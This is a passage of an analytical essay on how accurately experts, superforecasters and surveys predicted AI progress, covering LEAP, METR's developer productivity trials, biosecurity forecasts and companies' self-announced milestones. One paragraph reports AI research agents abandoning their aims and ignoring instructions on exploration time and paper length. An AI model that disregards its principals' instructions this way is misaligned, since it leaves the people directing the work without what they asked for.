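| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Both groups expected slower progress, and the superforecasters were further off. These four results are weak evidence that knowledge of AI beats general forecasting skill, especially as the same advances in language models contributed to all of them. The experts' higher expectations also may not have come from knowledge. On climate technology, the experts again expected more progress than the superforecasters, but were less accurate. They predicted that clean hydrogen would cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters predicted $4.50. It actually cost $7.50. The experts also expected machines to capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that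 year, while the superforecasters expected 0.32 million. The true amount was 0.01 million. The results in both fields would make sense if specialists tend to be optimistic about technology in their own field, and AI happened to progress fast enough to justify that optimism.

Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. The best and worst groups of participants differed by 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. Educated members of the public did worse, at 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, so some kind of expertise helped.

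Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation over a typical individual, as the theory of averaging predicts. But individuals were no more accurate than two simple rules, "nothing will change" and "the current trend will continue", and even the median was no more accurate than the trend rule. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that many questions concerned rare events that did not occur or quantities that change slowly. AI benchmarks fit neither description, and a forecast of no change on MATH would have been badly wrong. The result is therefore a good reason to ask how an expert's forecast differs from the trend, but it doesn't show that extrapolating the trend would have predicted the Olympiad gold.

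The Institute had also hoped to find out whose views about the distant future deserve the most trust, so it compared participants' accuracy on the resolved questions with their estimates of various catastrophic risks by 2100. The correlations were all close to zero, meaning that more accurate forecasters did not tend to give higher or lower risk estimates than less accurate ones.

### Good benchmark forecasts, poor revenue forecasts

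Forecasters did better in a survey that AI Digest, a website about AI progress, ran for 2025. According to the research group Epoch AI, the 421 respondents were mostly early in their careers, and half of them expected machines to outdo people at every task by 2030. Their median forecasts for the end of the year were close to the actual results on three of the five benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Start | Forecast | Result |
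|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | Machine-learning research problems | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath | Very hard mathematics | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Real software bugs | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld | Everyday computer use | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench | Hacking competitions | 35% | 62% | 82% |

The survey's respondents had to predict only one year ahead, while the XPT participants had to predict three. Most respondents also had the advantage of answering after OpenAI's o3 model, which appeared while the survey was open, had raised the best FrontierMath score from 2% to 24%. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* describes a ranking of 413 participants, 275 of whom made their predictions after o3 appeared. Belief in rapid progress does not explain the forecasts' accuracy, since respondents who expected human-level machines after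 2030 did slightly better than those who expected them sooner, though the difference was not significant.

The same people badly underestimated AI companies' revenue. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have a combined annualised revenue of $16 billion by the end of 2025, and the actual figure was $30.4 billion. Part of the error came from the survey's outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion, which Epoch AI says should have been about $6.4 billion. But many respondents expected revenue to double or triple, so they would have forecast at most about $19 billion even from the correct figure. They overestimated public concern, expecting 2% of Americans to name computers or technological advances as the country's most important problem, when about 0.6% did.

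This looks like what Kahneman and Klein call fractionated expertise, since the respondents were good at forecasting test results but not revenue or public opinion. The revenue result also shows that enthusiasts can underestimate AI, because these respondents expected faster progress than almost anyone and their revenue forecast was still too low by nearly half.

The survey also asked respondents to estimate the chance that OpenAI would raise its official risk rating for its models in each of four areas, so the outcomes depended on the company's opinion of its own product. OpenAI raised the rating in three areas, to which the median respondent had given chances of 60%, 30% and 65%. Those forecasts have a Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% each time. Some respondents had thought that OpenAI would be reluctant to report higher risks. The fourth question, about the models'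 ability to persuade people, has no answer because OpenAI dropped that category from its framework in April 2025.

### A standing panel of experts

The Forecasting Research Institute has since set up the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which asks the same people for new forecasts about once a month. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes 339 experts whom policymakers might consult: highly cited computer scientists, economists, technical staff at leading AI companies and policy specialists. Superforecasters and members of the public answer the same questions. The experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys and explained their forecasts in writing, so their answers are more considered than those of researchers responding to an unexpected email.

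Experts on the panel often disagreed deeply, which the median forecast doesn't show. The median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve or substantially help to solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous questions in mathematics, by 2040, but a quarter of the experts gave less than 30% and another quarter more than 81%. Across the questions on which experts could express uncertainty, about half of the total variation came from differences between experts and half from each expert's own uncertainty.

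The shorter-term forecasts for the Millennium problems were much lower. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025), experts gave a 10% chance by 2027 and 20% by 2030. OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026, and a proof of the Riemann hypothesis obtained with AI followed in November. A 10% forecast for something that happens has a Brier score of 0.81, where 0 is the best possible score and 1 is the worst.

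In explaining these forecasts, experts who gave high probabilities often cited a January 2025 statement by the head of Google DeepMind that the company and a group of mathematicians were close to solving one of the problems, perhaps within a year and a half. Those who gave low probabilities mostly ignored or dismissed such company claims. One cited the president of the Clay Institute, which awards the prizes, who had said in June 2025 that AI was "very far away" from contributing anything serious. DeepMind's statement proved the better guide to the timing, although a rival company announced the solution. It was sensible to discount a claim from a company with something to sell, but some experts seem to have given this one almost no weight.

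Whether a forecast has come true can still depend on the resolution criterion. Some forecasters who gave low estimates pointed out that the prize rules require at least two years between publication and an award, but LEAP had asked about solving a problem, not winning the prize. A stricter question on the forecasting site Metaculus, *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024), requires an AI system to solve the problem independently and a peer-reviewed journal to publish the proof. A proof that counts immediately for LEAP could therefore count for Metaculus only much later, or never. The 17 people who had answered the Metaculus question by mid-2026 gave a median date of December 2035.

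The panel has underestimated progress on other questions too. In late 2025 the median expert predicted that the best score on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* notes that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. A reader replied that the section then had only 15 problems, so GPT-5.2 had solved five. The four leading models before it had solved only one each, but together they had solved three different problems, so the advance looks smaller than GPT-5.2's score alone suggests.

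METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, estimates the length of software task, in hours of human expert work, that a model can complete 80% of the time. In April and May 2026 the panel forecast how this figure would grow. The best result was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of 2026 and eight hours by 2030, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. Superforecasters expected 3.5 hours by the end of 2026 and eight hours by 2028. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. Within three weeks, AI had made nearly all the progress that the experts had expected by the end of the year.

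These early results may exaggerate how much the panel underestimates AI progress. A forecast for 2030 can prove too low in 2026, but it can't prove too high until 2030. Any list of long-range forecasts that have already failed will therefore include only cases where AI moved faster than expected, even if the panel's errors eventually balance out. A fairer test would check all the forecasts for a given date once it arrives, counting errors in both directions. Many of the panel's forecasts for 2026 come due at the end of December.

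Between the summer of 2025 and the spring of 2026, both experts and superforecasters slightly raised their estimates of AI's impact by 2040. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 on a ten-point scale, on which credit cards rank at 7 and electricity at 8. The superforecasters' average rose more, from 7.50 to 7.89.

### Questions that make expert opinion the outcome

No objective measure can settle whether AGI exists, so forecasting organisations sometimes use experts' future opinions as the outcome. In spring 2026, LEAP asked experts for the chance that more than half of its panelists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. LEAP defined AGI as a commercial system that outperforms 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks they do, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance.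 Assuming such a majority forms, the median expert expected it by 2050.

The experts' even chance of AGI by 2050 applies only if the panel agrees before 2100, which they thought 80% likely. So the overall chance by 2050 is nearer 0.8 × 0.5 = 40%, not the 50% readers could easily infer, and it reaches 50% only in the late 2050s. A footnote in the Forecasting Research Institute's own summary adds to the confusion by giving a different standard for the milestone, beating the top human performance on most non-physical work tasks.

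The question is much better than "Will AI reach AGI?", since it specifies the occupations, the level and the cost. But applying the definition would require comparisons in every office profession, and probably no one will make them all. Panelists would have to vote from a general impression, much as the AI Impacts respondents did when they misjudged poker. LEAP is also a three-year project, and few of today's panelists will be available in 2099, so forecasters must imagine the opinions of people nobody has chosen yet.

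A majority rule can also let a small change of opinion reverse the outcome. If 49% of the panel agree one year that AGI exists and 51% agree the next, the outcome changes from no to yes, although AI has hardly changed.

Rewarding people for predicting each other's answers can also discourage them from reporting what only they know. Lehmann (2025), in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, gives the example of a player who earns points when two people label a picture the same way. If she recognizes the animal as an Iberian lynx but expects that others won't, she does best to write "lynx". Similarly, an AI researcher who knows of a serious flaw in a celebrated system would do best to forecast that the panel will be impressed, leaving out the knowledge an outsider most needs.

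The method can still work when forecasters must predict the answers of a group that is likely to find the truth. Lehmann describes an experiment by Ezra Karger and colleagues, who randomly assigned 1,284 online participants to different kinds of reward. Those rewarded for predicting superforecasters' answers made more accurate forecasts than those who just gave an opinion. But the participants may have trusted superforecasters much more than they would trust an ordinary panel. Lehmann reviewed more than 25 such methods and considers the evidence too sparse and weak to recommend them yet.

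In the XPT, experts gave a 9% chance, and superforecasters 1%, that Nick Bostrom, a philosopher known for his work on advanced AI, would affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. One person is easier to consult than a panel, but forecasters must then also guess at his standards, health and willingness to comment. Suppose a forecaster thinks AGI has a 20% chance of arriving by 2030, and that Bostrom would affirm it with 40% probability if it did and 1% if it did not. Her forecast should be 0.2 × 0.4 + 0.8 × 0.01, or about 9%. Someone who thinks AGI has only a 9% chance of arriving by then, and is certain that Bostrom would affirm it if and only if it did, would give the same forecast.

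### How a share of votes became a probability

In its first wave, LEAP gave panelists descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress and asked them to predict what percentage of the panel would choose each one in 2030 as the closest match to reality. The average answer for rapid progress was 23%. Murphy and colleagues first reported this as a 23% chance that the world would most resemble the rapid scenario.

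The blogger titotal, following up an objection by Yarrow Bouchard, showed why the two are different. Suppose an expert believes that rapid progress has a 23% chance. She expects 85% of the panel to recognise it if it happens, and 20% to choose "rapid" even if it does not. The share of votes she should expect is

0.23 × 0.85 + 0.77 × 0.20 = 0.35,

or 35%. The calculation also works backwards. If she expects a share of 23%, and p is the chance she gives to rapid progress, then 0.85p + 0.20(1 − p) = 0.23, which makes p less than 5%. The reported figure of 23% would overstate her belief about five times. It would be right only for an expert who thought the panel would be unanimous and correct.

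Her best answer also depends on the scoring rule. LEAP uses squared error, so she does best by giving the average of the possible outcomes, 35%. If it used absolute error, she would do best by giving the median, which is 20% because slower progress is more likely than not.

Few people would do this arithmetic in the middle of a long survey. The question was three and a half pages long, and at least one superforecaster on the panel, David Mathers, admitted misreading it. A footnote in the original paper described the question in yet another way, as the probability that the panel would choose each scenario. If the people who wrote the question confused its possible meanings, many respondents probably did too, and nobody can now tell how each of them read it.

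The Forecasting Research Institute corrected the wording in its paper and in its *Introducing LEAP* post. Karger, one of the project's leaders, defended the design by arguing that a forecast of the panel's vote can be scored in 2030, while a private opinion about "rapid" progress cannot. He also pointed out that the design separates a stubborn panelist's own view from the view he expects his colleagues to take. But titotal replied that a forecast that half the panel will say "rapid" could come from someone who thinks rapid progress is 50% likely or from someone who thinks the panel will choose at random. Instead, titotal proposes asking for the probability of each scenario directly, and then adding questions about the panel that can be scored.

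Bouchard also objected that the "slow" scenario was already ambitious, which correcting the wording does not fix. In that scenario, household robots could make coffee and load dishwashers in some homes by 2030, though slowly and with occasional help. Metaculus forecasters did not expect a reliable general household robot until 2032. Because the "slow" scenario was the slowest option, a panelist who expected almost no progress would have had to choose a scenario she considered too optimistic, and others may have taken it as a hint about what was normal.

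None of this affects LEAP's questions about benchmark scores or electricity use, and Karger fairly complained that critics had focused on one question out of 18. But that question was one of the few about AI progress as a whole, which made it one of the most likely to appear in headlines.

### Whether accurate forecasters make good judges

These accuracy scores depend on how the outcomes were judged or measured. Levermore and Alexander's judges decided which AI Impacts milestones had happened, METR measured the length of tasks, and OpenAI set its own risk ratings. A low Brier score means that a forecaster's predictions were close to those verdicts, even if the verdicts were wrong.

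Brier scores also depend on which questions are included. Metaculus calculated a score of 0.207 for its community's forecasts on yes-or-no questions about AI; an earlier analysis of a small subset of those questions had given 0.237. Neither score shows whether Metaculus users are better forecasters than the AI Impacts respondents, who scored 0.21, because the two groups answered different questions.

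Expert forecasters disagree about whether AI has reached a milestone in their own field. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* announced that the best AI systems now probably predict world events as well as superforecasters do. ForecastBench is the Institute's own benchmark. Good Judgment, the company that selects and employs superforecasters, objected in *Not So Fast* that the human scores came from a single exercise in July 2024, in which the superforecasters had worked largely alone and seldom updated their forecasts. The AI systems had improved in the two years since, but the human scores had not been updated.

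The Forecasting Research Institute and Good Judgment both know a great deal about forecasting, and both have a reputation at stake. They could agree on every score and still dispute whether superforecasters working alone in 2024 are the right standard. Skill at predicting elections does not settle that question, but the answer affects who gets credit for earlier forecasts. According to the Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future*, the statistician Nate Silver said in 2025 that AI would take 10 to 15 years to match the best human forecasters, while the economist Tyler Cowen said one to two. Cowen's forecast was correct if the Institute is right about the standard, but otherwise the question is still open.

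In a live contest on Metaculus, professional forecasters and AI systems answer the same questions at the same time, so the human baseline is current. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that a team of ten professionals beat a team of the ten best AI systems by an average of 0.26 points per question, down from about 20 points in the spring of 2025. Professionals also took the top four places in the individual ranking. The team result is far from statistically significant, so it is compatible with a small human lead, a small AI lead or none. Whether the result counts as parity depends on how large a gap one is willing to ignore and whether AI has to match the typical professional or the best one.

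## Experiments that compare expert judgement with measurement

Expert judgements about what AI can do today are easier to check than forecasts, because researchers can test them without waiting for future events. Whether AI helps people work faster is among the simplest questions to check, because researchers can time people working with and without it, then compare the result with what experts said.

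### Programmers who were slower than they thought

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush et al., 2025) reports such an experiment, which METR ran with 16 programmers who help maintain large open-source software projects and had worked on them for five years on average. The programmers listed real tasks, such as bugs to fix, and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin toss then usually decided whether they could use AI for that task. When AI was allowed, they could use any tool or none. Most used the code editor Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, which were then among the best models. They completed 246 tasks, which took about two hours each.

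Tasks took 19% longer when the programmers could use AI. The table applies that result and people's earlier expectations to a task that takes 100 minutes without AI.

| Source of the estimate | Change in time | Minutes with AI |
|---|---|---|
| 34 economists | 39% less | 61 |
| 54 machine-learning experts | 38% less | 62 |
| The programmers, beforehand | 24% less | 76 |
| The programmers, afterwards | 20% less | 80 |
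| Measurement | 19% more | 119 |

The confidence interval ran from 2% to 39% more time, so the size of the slowdown is quite uncertain, but even the lower end is far from what anyone predicted.

The outside experts had read a detailed description of the study, and they had reason to answer carefully because an accurate answer could earn them up to $50, or in some cases $100. Some of the machine-learning experts worked for leading AI companies, but the economists were mostly academics and were just as far off. A financial stake in AI therefore can't be the main reason for the error.

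The experts may have relied on earlier experiments with less realistic tasks. Becker and colleagues mention one by Sida Peng and others, in which programmers using AI built a basic web server 56% faster. In *How much does AI impact development speed?*, Paradis, Grey and colleagues (2024) gave 96 Google engineers a more complex task and estimated that AI shortened it by about 21%, with a wide margin of error. The experts' forecasts of 38% and 39% fall between those two results. But unlike the participants in those experiments, who worked on tasks that researchers had set, the METR programmers worked on code they knew very well. Becker and colleagues found some evidence that AI slowed the METR programmers most on the kinds of task they knew best.

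The programmers' own mistake is more surprising, since they had just done the work. They predicted fairly well how long tasks would take, with correlations of about 0.6 between predicted and actual times. But each of them did each task only once, with or without AI, and so never saw how long it would have taken the other way. In Kahneman and Klein's terms, they had good feedback on whether their code worked but almost none on whether AI had saved time. Some also said that working with AI took less effort, which may have made the work feel faster.

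One of the 16 developers explained in *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts* that some tasks never entered the study because they seemed too important or daunting to risk having to do without AI. The developer also thought it would be a mistake to cite the result three months later. A reader replied that this sounded like a search for reasons to dismiss an unwelcome finding. That may be true, but METR's next trial also missed tasks that developers didn't want to risk doing without AI.

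### When people refuse to work without AI

METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original programmers and 47 new ones, who worked on more than 800 tasks. The returning programmers took 18% less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new programmers took 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include zero, so AI may have made no difference to either group.

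METR thinks both figures probably understate the benefit. When it surveyed the programmers, 30% to 50% said they had kept some tasks out of the study because they did not want to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would otherwise take 20. Other people declined to take part, although lower pay ($50 an hour instead of $150) probably contributed. Some participants ran AI agents in the background while working on something else, and found it hard to say how long a task had taken.

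*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* estimates how much the missing tasks and people might affect the result. Its adjustment raises the estimated speedup from 6% to 20%. Because the adjustment deliberately uses assumptions that favour large speedups, the 20% figure is useful for showing how much speedup selection could hide, but it is not a best guess.

The 19% slowdown therefore applies to early 2025 tools used by people who knew their projects unusually well, and it is a poor guide to how AI affects programmers in late 2026. A programmer who believed throughout 2025 that AI cut their working time by 20% would have been badly wrong in the spring and perhaps about right by the autumn, even though their judgement had not improved.

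The evidence that people misjudge their own gains may stay valid for longer, because it is more about people than about models. But it comes from the same 16 programmers. In May 2026 METR knew of no other study that compared self-reports with a field experiment using the same people and the same measure.

METR (2026) surveyed 349 programmers, researchers and other technical workers. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, which would mean that tasks took 67% less time. When METR asked how much more valuable their work had become, the median answer was only 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the wording of the question. Both answers could be accurate. For example, a researcher might use AI to build an interactive chart in a tenth of the time, but would not have bothered to build it without AI.

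Some of the answers appear exaggerated, though. Seven people claimed at least a tenfold increase in value on two or more questions. METR could see the public work of two of them, and was confident that both had overstated the change. Only about 2% of the people it emailed replied, and enthusiasts may have been more willing to answer.

METR's own employees reported the smallest gains in value of any group. METR tentatively thinks that knowing about the first trial brought their estimates closer to the truth. That knowledge may also have made them too sceptical, or they may do work that AI helps with less. The survey did not measure anyone's actual gain, so its results can't be used to tell which explanation is right.

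### Biology experts who were wrong in both directions

By contrast, experts underestimated AI's progress on a written test of troubleshooting laboratory experiments. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* describes a survey in which 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters estimated when AI would match the best of five teams of virologists on the test. According to *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the median respondent expected this after 2030. The Institute and SecureBio, which had helped create the test, then found that OpenAI's o3 model had reached that level by April 2025, within months of the survey.

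The respondents made a forecast, but their error was mostly about the state of AI at the time, because they put a milestone at least five years away when it was only months away. Many of the experts had a doctorate and laboratory experience, neither of which requires trying the latest models on difficult questions. The superforecasters also expected a long wait, as they had for AI benchmarks in the 2022 tournament, so biologists' pride in their own subject can't be the whole explanation.

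The Institute later found that forecasters erred in the opposite direction. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict the result of a randomised trial run by Active Site, a non-profit. In the trial, 153 novices had eight weeks to complete three laboratory tasks. Some could use the internet, and others could also use several AI models from summer 2025. The table gives the median predictions for the share of novices who would complete all three tasks.

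| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Measured result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

If the two groups were about the same size, five people succeeded without AI and four with it. Those numbers are too small to rule out a modest benefit from AI, but they make it unlikely that 27% was right.

The virologists made the worst predictions, mainly because they overestimated novices, expecting 30% to succeed without AI. People who have practised a skill for years can easily forget how hard it was to learn. The virologists made a smaller error about the effect of AI, which they expected to raise the success rate by about ten percentage points, compared with the 15 points implied by the medians for all forecasters. The differences between the groups of forecasters were not statistically significant, so this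 is only weak evidence that superforecasters predict such trials better than virologists do.

Experts in these two studies misjudged two different milestones. They expected AI to answer questions about laboratory work later than it did, and they thought it was closer to helping a beginner do that work than it was.

### How often experts agree with each other

Some abilities, such as judging which research is worth doing, can't be measured by timing a task or checking answers against a key. This ability matters to anyone who wants AI to do research on its own. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested it by comparing AI models' choices between proposals for AI safety research with those of experienced researchers.

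Ten researchers scored 135 proposals written by an AI model, with four researchers, in two pairs, scoring each proposal. They first worked alone, then discussed disagreements within their pairs and revised their scores. Before the discussions, researchers from different pairs agreed on which of two proposals was better only 53% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

Discussion did not raise overall agreement, which was 49% afterwards. When researchers said they were strongly confident, however, discussion raised agreement from 59% to 68%. Baig and colleagues then built their benchmark from 92 pairs of proposals in which a strongly confident researcher had scored one at least two points higher than the other on a five-point scale. They estimate that other researchers agree with those preferences 77% of the time. A more common method gives an estimate of 83% but covers only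 50 of the pairs.

Experts therefore agreed on 77% of the cases chosen for being clear, but on 53% of cases before any selection. If two people each independently choose the better proposal with probability p, they agree with probability p² + (1 − p)². Agreement of 77% would mean that each is right about 87% of the time, and agreement of 53% about 62% of the time. This assumes that one proposal really is better and that both people do better than chance.

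In the recorded discussions, 17% of disagreements came from one researcher misreading the proposal and 9% from not knowing about earlier work. Another 23% came from different expectations, such as how well a technique would work, which an experiment might settle. But 21% came from giving different weight to importance, novelty and the chance of success, and these disagreements may not have a right answer.

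The best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, chose the researchers' preferred proposal in 60% of the benchmark's comparisons. The comparable figure for the researchers is 77%, because their 53% includes the unclear cases. This comparison measures only how closely a model matches these researchers, so a model with better judgement than theirs would lose marks whenever it disagreed with them.

Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, asked experts to judge finished research instead of proposals. They gave AI agents, systems that can carry out long tasks on their own, the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to the NeurIPS conference. The papers' authors then graded the results. The agents did all the engineering, but the authors rejected both of the agents' papers. The agents had abandoned their most ambitious aims within a day and had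 not followed instructions about how long to explore and how long the paper should be.

People who have just spent months on a question know where the difficulties are and may notice a weakness that an overworked peer reviewer would miss, but they may also undervalue an approach that differs from their own. Anyone can check a paper's length, but the more important verdict, that the research was not good enough, depends on the authors' judgement. Two papers are also too few to establish a failure rate. If agents succeeded at a third of such projects, they would still fail at both 44% of the time.

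### Why experts err in both directions

Outdated experience should make people underestimate AI, since the models they remember are worse than the current ones. That fits the results of the virology test, and the survey respondents who did not know that AI had already won at poker. But outdated experience can't explain why METR's programmers overestimated tools they were using that week, or why forecasters expected AI to help novices in the laboratory more than it did.

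The programmers' later beliefs could have come from their impressions of the tasks, but the economists and machine-learning experts had no such impressions and more likely reasoned from studies of other tasks. Similar reasoning might explain the laboratory forecasts, if the forecasters took AI's impressive answers as a sign of how much it would help a beginner with practical work.

Experts in these studies underestimated AI's score on a test and overestimated how much it helped people. A test question usually contains everything needed to answer it, but at work someone has to explain the problem to the AI, notice its mistakes and do whatever it can't. The programmers in METR's study accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions in Cursor and, when AI was allowed, spent about 9% of their time reviewing and correcting its output. Experts may therefore underestimate AI's ability to pass an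 exam and overestimate its ability to speed up a profession.

Forecasters underestimated how much people would pay for AI in 2025, at work and elsewhere, which seems to contradict this. But people may pay for a tool because they believe it saves time or makes work easier. Many of METR's programmers kept using Cursor after a trial in which AI slowed them down on average.

These studies probably make experts look worse than they are. A trial in which AI cut the time programmers needed by 24%, as they had predicted, would have attracted much less attention. Each study also covers one kind of work, often with very few people, so a count of overestimates and underestimates would be weak evidence of which is more common.

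The results also become outdated quickly, and repeating METR's trial with newer tools is hard because many programmers won't work without AI. METR suggests running shorter experiments with higher pay, or assigning everyone the same tasks. Assigned tasks would stop programmers from holding back the work where AI helps most, but would also bring back the artificial conditions that the first trial was designed to avoid.

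## Case record: AI companies announcing their own milestones

AI companies announce milestones without waiting for experiments like METR's, so the public often has to judge a claim from what the company publishes and what outsiders can discover. Several announcements by OpenAI and Google DeepMind since October 2025 show how such claims arise and whether outsiders can check them.

These cases cannot show how often companies are wrong, because the claims people remember are mostly the ones that caused an argument. Suppose a company makes 200 claims in a year, 10 of them false, and journalists write about eight of the false ones and 12 of the true ones. Someone judging by that coverage would think 40% of the company's claims were false, when the real figure is 5%. The bias could also run the other way, if outsiders cannot check most claims and false ones go unnoticed.

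### The Erdős problems

The mathematician Paul Erdős posed hundreds of problems, and another mathematician, Thomas Bloom, runs a website that tracks which are solved. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, an OpenAI vice president, posted that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten "previously unsolved" Erdős problems and made progress on 11 others.

Bloom called this "a dramatic misrepresentation", according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI's 'embarrassing' math* (2025). His site lists a problem as open if he doesn't know of a paper that solves it. GPT-5 had found such papers, all written by people. Weil deleted his post. Sébastien Bubeck, an OpenAI researcher who had also promoted the results, acknowledged that the model had found only solutions in the literature, but added that searching the literature is hard. That is fair, since a mathematician about to spend a year on a problem would want to know that someone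 had already solved it.

The correction came within days because anyone could read the proofs in the papers, and because Bloom knew exactly what "open" meant on his own list. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called the episode embarrassing. He had a competitive motive for saying so, but readers could check the error without relying on him.

A company can wrongly announce a milestone that its system is close to reaching, so the mistake is weak evidence of how far AI was from solving such problems. Eleven months later, OpenAI announced that one of its models had produced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which is far more famous than any problem on Weil's list.

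OpenAI was more careful in a later collection of examples of GPT-5 helping scientists. OpenAI listed rediscoveries of known results separately from new results, and described them all as "curated illustrations" rather than a systematic sample. The examples show that GPT-5 sometimes helped researchers, but not how often it wasted their time.

### The automated research intern

Outsiders had much less evidence to go on when OpenAI announced an internal milestone. In October 2025, its chief executive, Sam Altman, set deadlines of September 2026 for an intern-level AI research assistant and March 2028 for a more capable AI researcher, according to eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here*. On 6 September 2026, the company announced that it had met the first deadline.

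OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines a research intern as a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an ‘Automated Research Intern’* (2026) points out that OpenAI set the goal, wrote the definition, took the measurements and published the assessment.

Much of OpenAI's evidence concerned how heavily its researchers used AI agents. By mid-August the median researcher was using more than $600 worth a day at customer prices, and agents did 3.1 workdays of activity for every workday of human labour. These figures show how much work OpenAI gives to agents, but not how many researchers the agents could replace, as eWeek observed. They don't show how much time the agents save either, since many of the programmers in METR's first trial kept using an AI tool that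 had slowed them down on average.

Researchers were also running more experiments per person than at any time since OpenAI began counting in January 2025. But OpenAI noted that it had much more computing power than before, which would allow more experiments even if the agents contributed nothing.

The more direct evidence was how often agents succeeded at the tasks researchers gave them. OpenAI used an AI system to judge this and left out tasks whose outcome was unclear. Success rates generally rose between January and July. But among successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours, more than half had needed a human to intervene at least once. Agents therefore completed fewer than half of the judged tasks of that length without human intervention.

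None of this contradicts the announcement, because OpenAI's definition allows for human direction, and human interns need help too. But the definition has no minimum success rate, so an agent that completed one three-day task in ten could arguably satisfy it.

OpenAI published clearer figures on 18 November, in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*. It estimated that in October its agents had completed, without help, 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. They succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, but only 25% at writing the code that serves models to users.

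In the November figures, the AI finished slightly less than half of its tasks without help, and it was far better at some kinds of work than others. Those tasks were much shorter than projects that take days, which are presumably harder. Yet someone who read only the September announcement might think the AI could be left alone with a project for days, like a junior colleague.

The doubling since March is impressive, but it is hard to say how much of it came from better agents. Researchers may have learned which tasks to keep for themselves, which would raise the success rate even if the agents hadn't improved. But OpenAI also found that researchers were delegating more complex work over time, which would hide some of the improvement.

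OpenAI had an obvious interest in meeting a deadline that its chief executive had set in public. But OpenAI also supplied the evidence that most weakens the announcement, including the number of interventions and the finding that agents did very little high-level planning. The company's interests were also mixed, because evidence that AI is speeding up AI research advertises its product but also supports warnings about the technology. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, reported that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called at the same time for AI companies to slow down and for mandatory safety rules.

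The 2028 goal will be even harder to judge. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft call AGI pointless, then make it the linchpin*, Altman and Pachocki said they would "define what that means" when the time came, which would let OpenAI fit the definition to the system it had built.

### Google DeepMind's two accounts

Google DeepMind was more modest about its own research in October 2026. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026), it reported no significant speed-up in its AI progress, although AI wrote most of its production code. Its internal index of AI capability had risen at a steady rate, and people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, but DeepMind attributed that to more computing power and organisational investment.

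Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the company's leaders, had a different emphasis in an interview published on 29 November. He called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build its successors, a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

Both statements could be true. Suppose each improvement takes 20% more work to find than the last, and AI does the extra work. Progress would continue at the same rate, so the index would show no speed-up, but progress would have slowed without AI. A company can also release models more often without improving them faster, if each release is a smaller step. The later statement may also refer partly to gains made after the October report.

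Google's October report probably deserves more weight because it came with measurements. It also fits an outside test by Epoch AI that month, in which two leading models failed to invent a training method as good as a recent human one. The report is not clearly an admission against interest. Google would presumably like to seem as advanced as OpenAI, but it might also want to reassure governments that worry about AI improving itself out of control.

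OpenAI's figures conflict less with DeepMind's than they seem to, because OpenAI counted completed tasks, while DeepMind measured the pace of progress, which also depends on computing power and on choosing the right ideas. OpenAI warned that overall progress probably wouldn't keep up with its figures for code and experiments.

### The AGI clause

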